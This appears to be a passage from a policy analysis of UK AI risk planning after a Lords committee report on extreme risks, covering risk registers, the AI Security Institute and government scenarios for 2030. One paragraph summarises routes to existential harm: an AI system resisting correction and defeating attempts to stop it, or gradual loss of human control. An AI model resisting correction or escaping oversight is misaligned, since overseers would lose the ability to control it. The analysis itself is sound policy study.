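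The committee then recommended a global disease surveillance scheme and agreements to share data on new infections. Ministers accepted this, and the Cabinet Office cited its support for a pathogen surveillance network at the World Health Organization and its plan to renew the 2018 Biological Security Strategy. But surveillance detects an outbreak after it has started and does little to control the research that might cause one. The committee wrote that international agreements would be needed for the highest-security laboratories, but it did not recommend any particular control on dual-use research.

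The description of dual-use research would fit much work on AI, and the committee warned in its summary, in general terms, about the malicious use of technologies "which could be used for good or ill". The committee probably treated biology and AI differently because of the evidence available. For biology, it could consider past attacks, known accidents, an existing government strategy and a pandemic in progress. The AI witnesses offered mainly analogies and possible futures, which are harder to turn into a recommendation for a particular department.

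### What the general proposals would have done for AI

Several of the committee's general proposals would nevertheless have changed how officials assessed AI. Reassessing fast-changing risks more often would have let them respond to a new capability without waiting two years for the next edition, but they would still have had to work out what to look for. Hilton pointed out that officials added volcanic ash to the assessment only in 2012, after two Icelandic eruptions, although records from the 1700s had long suggested the danger. Officials could have found that evidence by looking further back, but there are no comparable records of accidents with advanced AI.

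The proposed 15-year assessment has the same weakness. In an invented example, a particular AI accident has a one-in-a-million chance of happening this year, and the chance doubles annually. It would first reach the entry threshold of 1 in 100,000 in the fifth year, but its total chance over 15 years would be about 3%, so a 15-year assessment would include an accident that a two-year one would leave out. But the result depends on the rate of growth, which nobody can measure for an accident that has never happened. If the chance grew by half each year, the 15-year total would be about 0.09%. On a scale where each point means a fivefold increase, the two totals are more than two points apart.

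Using several scenarios would have avoided relying on one such guess. Officials could have written, for example, one scenario in which criminals use AI for fraud and cyberattacks and another in which an automated control system fails. Each would still have needed a likelihood score under the existing method, and Cave's objection would still have applied, because separate AI scenarios would not show how the technology changed the other risks on the list.

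The committee also recommended more use of futures methods, which CSER had applied to AI. For near-term misuse, Avin and colleagues described bringing together varied experts and adding a "red team", a group that thinks like an adversary to widen the range of scenarios. For longer-term developments, they combined theory with surveys to identify milestones to watch.

Beard warned the committee against the "hype" surrounding such methods. He said some trained forecasters make very good predictions about 12 months ahead, but there was no real evidence that any individual was better than another beyond that. He saw foresight as a structured way of combining what different people already know. It fails if participants defer to supposed experts or believe that nothing they say will matter. Outsiders must also be able to see who took part so that they can point out who was missing, which is difficult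 when an assessment is classified. Thornhill, who sat on a technology council, had found that its forecasts for individual technologies no longer held once members discussed combining them.

If Beard was right, planners would gain little from a 15-year likelihood score for AI but could still use a 15-year description of what might happen. Sir Oliver Letwin's evidence suggests a different way to deal with this uncertainty. He wanted flexible responses that "do not depend on having guessed what will happen", because no list will include every shock. A hospital needs backup power whether a storm or a faulty algorithm has cut off the supply. General resilience would limit the damage from many AI failures, but it would not help a regulator decide which systems were too dangerous to connect to the grid.

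### Scanning for new technology

At the January session Lord Willetts asked how the government's scanning of industrial technologies could feed into its assessment of risks. Beard answered mainly with advice on how to run foresight exercises. In June 2021 the Prime Minister announced an Office for Science and Technology Strategy under Sir Patrick Vallance, with an "insights function" to assess capabilities and inform the government about emerging technologies, such as AI. The committee, citing Vallance's evidence, noted in paragraph 42 that there were no plans for this function to inform the NSRA, the country's main list of risks.

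In its reply of March 2022, the Cabinet Office named the team the Technology and Science Insights function and placed it in the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. Officials cited the team as one way the government would learn about emerging technology when they responded to the proposal for an independent preparedness office, but they did not promise to connect it to the NSRA. They accepted the recommendation on futures methods, though most of the supporting measures they listed were training, including a module for senior civil servants and quarterly courses open to all of Whitehall.

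The same reply did promise a Foresight project linked directly to the NSRA. The Government Office for Science would study how long-term trends might evolve, and how they could create new risks or interact with those already in the assessment. This was close to what Cave had asked for, since it would trace one cause across many dangers. Officials gave population ageing, climate change and the use of digital technology as examples of these trends, but did not mention AI specifically. The Chronic Risks Analysis of 2025 had a similar purpose.

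## AI in UK risk planning after the report, and the question of influence

AI entered the government's published risk documents after the committee reported. The Cabinet Office listed it among the country's chronic risks, and ministers separately set up a body to test the most capable AI models. The committee can claim some credit for changes to risk assessment in general, but there is little evidence that it influenced the work on AI.

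### The debate of January 2023

The Lords debated the report on 12 January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Lord Clement-Jones, a committee member who had earlier chaired a Lords inquiry into AI, spoke most directly about AI. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, he said he had joined the committee hoping to examine extreme and existential risks, especially those from new technologies such as AI. He said members had instead found a system that rarely covered more than the next two years. He named climate change and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, as long-term risks for which planning was inadequate. His account suggests that the report contains so little on AI partly because the faults of the general system also took up much of the members' attention.

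In the speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Lord Rees warned of engineered viruses, massive cyberattacks, failures of infrastructure and accidental nuclear war, but did not mention AI. He thought assessing likelihood over two years was not enough for threats that rise year on year, and wanted the country to plan "maybe 20 years ahead". The argument fits AI well. Lord Mair spoke of AI only as a tool for monitoring ageing dams, bridges and tunnels.

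Baroness Neville-Rolfe, replying for the government, said officials had addressed the committee's points by changing the NSRA, reorganising crisis planning in the Cabinet Office and starting to improve resilience to chronic risks such as climate change and AI. According to Parallel Parliament, she said chronic risks needed a different response from floods or terrorism. When Lord Clement-Jones asked whether the new method would look more than five years ahead, she agreed that the main focus was on the next five and offered to come back to him.

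### AI in the registers

In the foreword to the 2023 register, ministers wrote that technologies such as AI were bringing opportunities "but also a number of risks" (UK government, 2023). However, AI did not receive a scored entry. The Cabinet Office reserved those for acute risks, meaning distinct events that call for an emergency response, and promised a separate process for chronic ones. It said this would keep the register usable for emergency planners.

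The next edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), was published in January and covers chronic risks in two pages of its chapter on method, apart from the scored entries. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published that July, treats them more fully. It covers 26 risks and has an entry on the "use and capability" of AI. Its editors in the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science did not give these risks probability scores, which they considered less useful for dangers that last for years and affect many systems at once. They reviewed the literature, used scenarios and workshops to consider what might come next, and then mapped how chronic and acute risks affect one another.

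The mapping links AI to several other dangers. For example, a few dominant technology companies can afford to develop the leading models, which concentrates the risk in those companies. Officials also suggested an exercise in which an organisation combines several chronic risks into one story and follows the consequences for up to 20 years. In their example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, firms try to hire more people to defend their computers, and a shortage of skilled workers leaves many firms exposed. Stephen Cave had raised this kind of combination with the committee in 2021.

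The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, still listed AI as a chronic risk, without a score of its own. The edition has seven new entries, according to Defence Online, including cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water supplies and police systems. Another covers a "digital resilience failure", based on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. In its guide to the register, the government explained that AI can automate cyberattacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled attackers attempt them. AI therefore affects the scores of other risks.

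This classification determines who has to plan. A scored risk has its own lead department, but work on AI falls to the owners of all the acute risks, who must take account of chronic risks at every update. For instance, the owner of the entry on attacks against water supplies should consider what AI lets an attacker do. Local emergency planners then receive information about AI's effects as part of scenarios they already use.

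The arrangement suits dangers that AI makes worse, but is less suited to a new kind of accident that begins with an AI system itself, such as a system escaping its operators' control. Climate change is also a chronic risk, and the register has separate entries for the floods and heatwaves it brings. The guide names no comparable entry for an accident that begins with AI, which could be as sudden as a power failure.

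In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios of this kind. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not promise that it would. He replied that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which covered loss of control along with risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. The department therefore has scenarios for the danger, but Jarvis gave no likelihood or impact for them, so readers cannot compare them with a pandemic or a national power failure, as they can with other risks in the public register.

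### The taskforce, the summit and the institute

The second route began in April 2023, when the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding. Foundation models are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and ChatGPT runs on one. The technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair in June, and the group was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September.

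On 1 and 2 November 2023 the government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, published the week before, said the summit would deal with risks from the most advanced AI, including its use by non-state actors for cyberattacks. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on these risks. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

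The institute now concentrates on risks with serious security implications. The AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, listed these as cyber misuse, chemical and biological risks, and the ability of AI systems to act autonomously. Officials can use the institute's tests to learn what a model can do. To judge the national risk, they also need to know who would use that ability, against what targets, and how well the country could cope. Those questions are for the departments that contribute to the NSRA.

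### "Future Risks of Frontier AI"

For the summit, officials wrote a discussion paper with two annexes, which the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) page describes as not representing government policy. One annex, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew partly on intelligence assessments and looked about two years ahead. The other, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), looked ahead to 2030. The Government Office for Science wrote it after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September 2023.

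The experts disagreed widely. Their estimates for the arrival of AGI ran from 2025 to 2070 to never. The office therefore treated numerical forecasting as a limited tool and built scenarios around five uncertainties:

- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it, who can use it, and what shortages of computing power or data hold it back
- how well safety measures work
- how widely people and businesses use it
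- how far countries cooperate

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of this work, explains how the office turned the list into scenarios. Officials defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 for each of the five uncertainties, which gave 32 possible combinations. They then compared the outcomes in pairs and removed every combination containing two that could not plausibly occur together. Each incompatible pair appears in eight of the 32 combinations, so this shortens the list quickly. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

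| Scenario | The most advanced AI in 2030 | Who controls it | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | autonomous agents built by combining systems | open-source developers | accidents, cyberattacks, terrorists seeking biological weapons |
| AI disrupts the workforce | narrow systems that automate many jobs | large technology firms | unemployment, inequality, public backlash |
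| AI "Wild West" | moderately capable systems, very convincing fakes | many firms and countries | fraud and other misuse on a scale that overwhelms the authorities |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | a system its maker calls AGI | one large company, with rivals close behind | evaluators cannot tell whether it is safe |
| AI disappoints | modest improvement on 2023 | large firms, with smaller ones catching up | errors, some misuse, weak economic growth |

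The office left new government action out of the scenarios so that policymakers could add their own policies and see what changed. It also left out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts thought that government would have to intervene to deal with the risks fully. The scenarios are therefore more pessimistic than a forecast would be.

One measure mentioned in the paper, a rule that developers must report when they train very large models, shows how such a test works. In the "knife edge" scenario, the rule would probably catch the dangerous system, because a big company needs vast computing power to build it. In the first scenario, the rule could easily fail, because open-source developers get their breakthrough by combining smaller systems, and many of them work abroad. A minister who had considered only one of these scenarios might trust the rule far too much or dismiss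 it too soon.

In the UK government paper, officials found too little evidence to rule out that future AI could threaten human existence, but reported that many experts thought this very unlikely. To pose such a threat, an AI system would need influence over something like weapons or financial markets, and the ability to defeat attempts to stop it. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A system might pursue its goal in a way that harms people and resist correction. One company's model might come to underlie many essential services, which then fail together. Or people might gradually hand over control until they could no longer take it back. The second is the kind of cascading failure the committee worried about, and the third is a chronic risk.

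#### How it compares with the committee's proposal

The Government Office for Science's 2023 paper has five scenarios, and the committee had also wanted several scenarios for many risks. The committee proposed that each scenario be an event in the NSRA, with a score and a department to prepare for it, whereas each scenario in the 2023 paper describes a whole world in which many events might happen. The paper uses the government's standard probability terms for some individual judgements, calling it "highly likely" (80–90%) that a few companies would go on building the leading models in the near future. It gives no likelihoods for the five scenarios, and no department had to draw up an emergency plan for any of them.

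An emergency planner would find these scenarios hard to use directly. "AI Wild West", for example, does not specify how many days without computers a hospital should prepare for. But writing the scenarios does not require guessing at probabilities. The paper is closer to the committee's separate recommendation on futures methods. Its horizon of about seven years falls between the five years the government adopted and the 15 the committee wanted.

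In the 2023 scenario "AI disappoints", systems in 2030 still struggle with tasks of several steps and usually need close supervision. By June 2026 the Government Office for Science was describing AI that already worked with high autonomy and surpassed experts in certain fields, so progress had overtaken that scenario. The office replaced all the 2023 scenarios, working with the AI Security Institute and the science department. It added job losses as a sixth uncertainty and grouped five new scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or accelerates sharply. If it accelerates sharply, AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task and developers neglect safety as they race one another.

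The office's judgement of the danger also became firmer. One of its key findings in 2026 was that AI could cause serious and "potentially even existential harms" unless governments intervened. The speed of this change supports the committee's general point that officials should reassess fast-moving risks more often than others. The new scenarios still have no likelihoods.

### Did the report influence the work on AI?

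The report cannot have influenced the National AI Strategy, which the government published in September 2021, more than two months before the committee reported. In the strategy, the government already said it took seriously the long-term risk of AGI with the wrong goals. The committee had held a hearing on AI in January 2021, but no known document connects it with the strategy. The other developments came after the report, but 16 months passed between the report and the taskforce, which leaves plenty of time for other causes.

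The citations don't show that the committee had influence either. The 2023 paper on future risks has almost 190 references, including a briefing on AI from the House of Lords Library, but it does not cite *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. That omission is weak evidence by itself, since most of the references are to technical research and officials need not cite everything they have read. The similarity of method also proves little. The Government Office for Science worked from its own Futures Toolkit, and the committee had taken its definitions of futures and foresight from a guide by the same office, so the committee may have borrowed from the office rather than influenced it.

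The subjects also differ. Loss of control was prominent in the summit papers, but the inquiry's record contains little about it.

The UK government paper thanks some of the people and institutions that contributed to the committee's inquiry. They include Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who co-wrote the centre's evidence to the committee, and the Alan Turing Institute, whose researchers had told the committee about the velocity of risks. The paper also thanks Avin's colleague Haydn Belfield. But Avin had published on the misuse of AI well before the inquiry and was an obvious person to consult. The acknowledgements list seven people from Google DeepMind and none of the four witnesses from the committee's AI session.

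Sir Patrick Vallance is the most prominent link between the inquiry and later policy. He became science minister in July 2024, in the department that houses the AI Security Institute, but the institute was already eight months old. He had left the Government Office for Science at about the time it began the 2023 paper. He already objected to the two-year outlook when he appeared before the committee, so his views are not evidence of the committee's influence. Hogarth, who led the taskforce, was neither a member of the committee nor one of its AI witnesses.

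Developments in AI explain the timing much better. ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022, and within five months the government had set up a taskforce on the kind of model behind it. In March 2023 researchers and technologists published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and later that month many leading researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak announced the summit in June. The companies had their own interests, and officials warned in the 2023 paper that commercial incentives were highly likely to affect what industry figures said in public and in private.

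If an earlier report on extreme risks influenced the taskforce, *Future Proof* is more likely to have done so than the committee's report. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published it in June 2021, six months before the committee reported. It too proposed a chief risk officer for the government, but it also made recommendations about AI, including that the government track AI research more closely and bring in more technical experts. The taskforce did both. This similarity does not establish influence, and many other people were asking for the same things by 2023.

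No known document shows that the committee's report influenced the taskforce, the summit or the institute. There is better evidence that it influenced the Chronic Risks Analysis. The Government Office for Science, which helped to write the analysis, was also due to carry out the Foresight project that ministers had promised the committee in 2022, and Neville-Rolfe presented the work on chronic risks as part of the government's answer to the committee. She also called the report "influential", though she was thanking the committee and had reason to be generous. The committee may therefore have helped to create the list of chronic risks, but the government seems to have decided on its own to put AI on it, since AI was in neither the committee's recommendations nor the 2022 promise.
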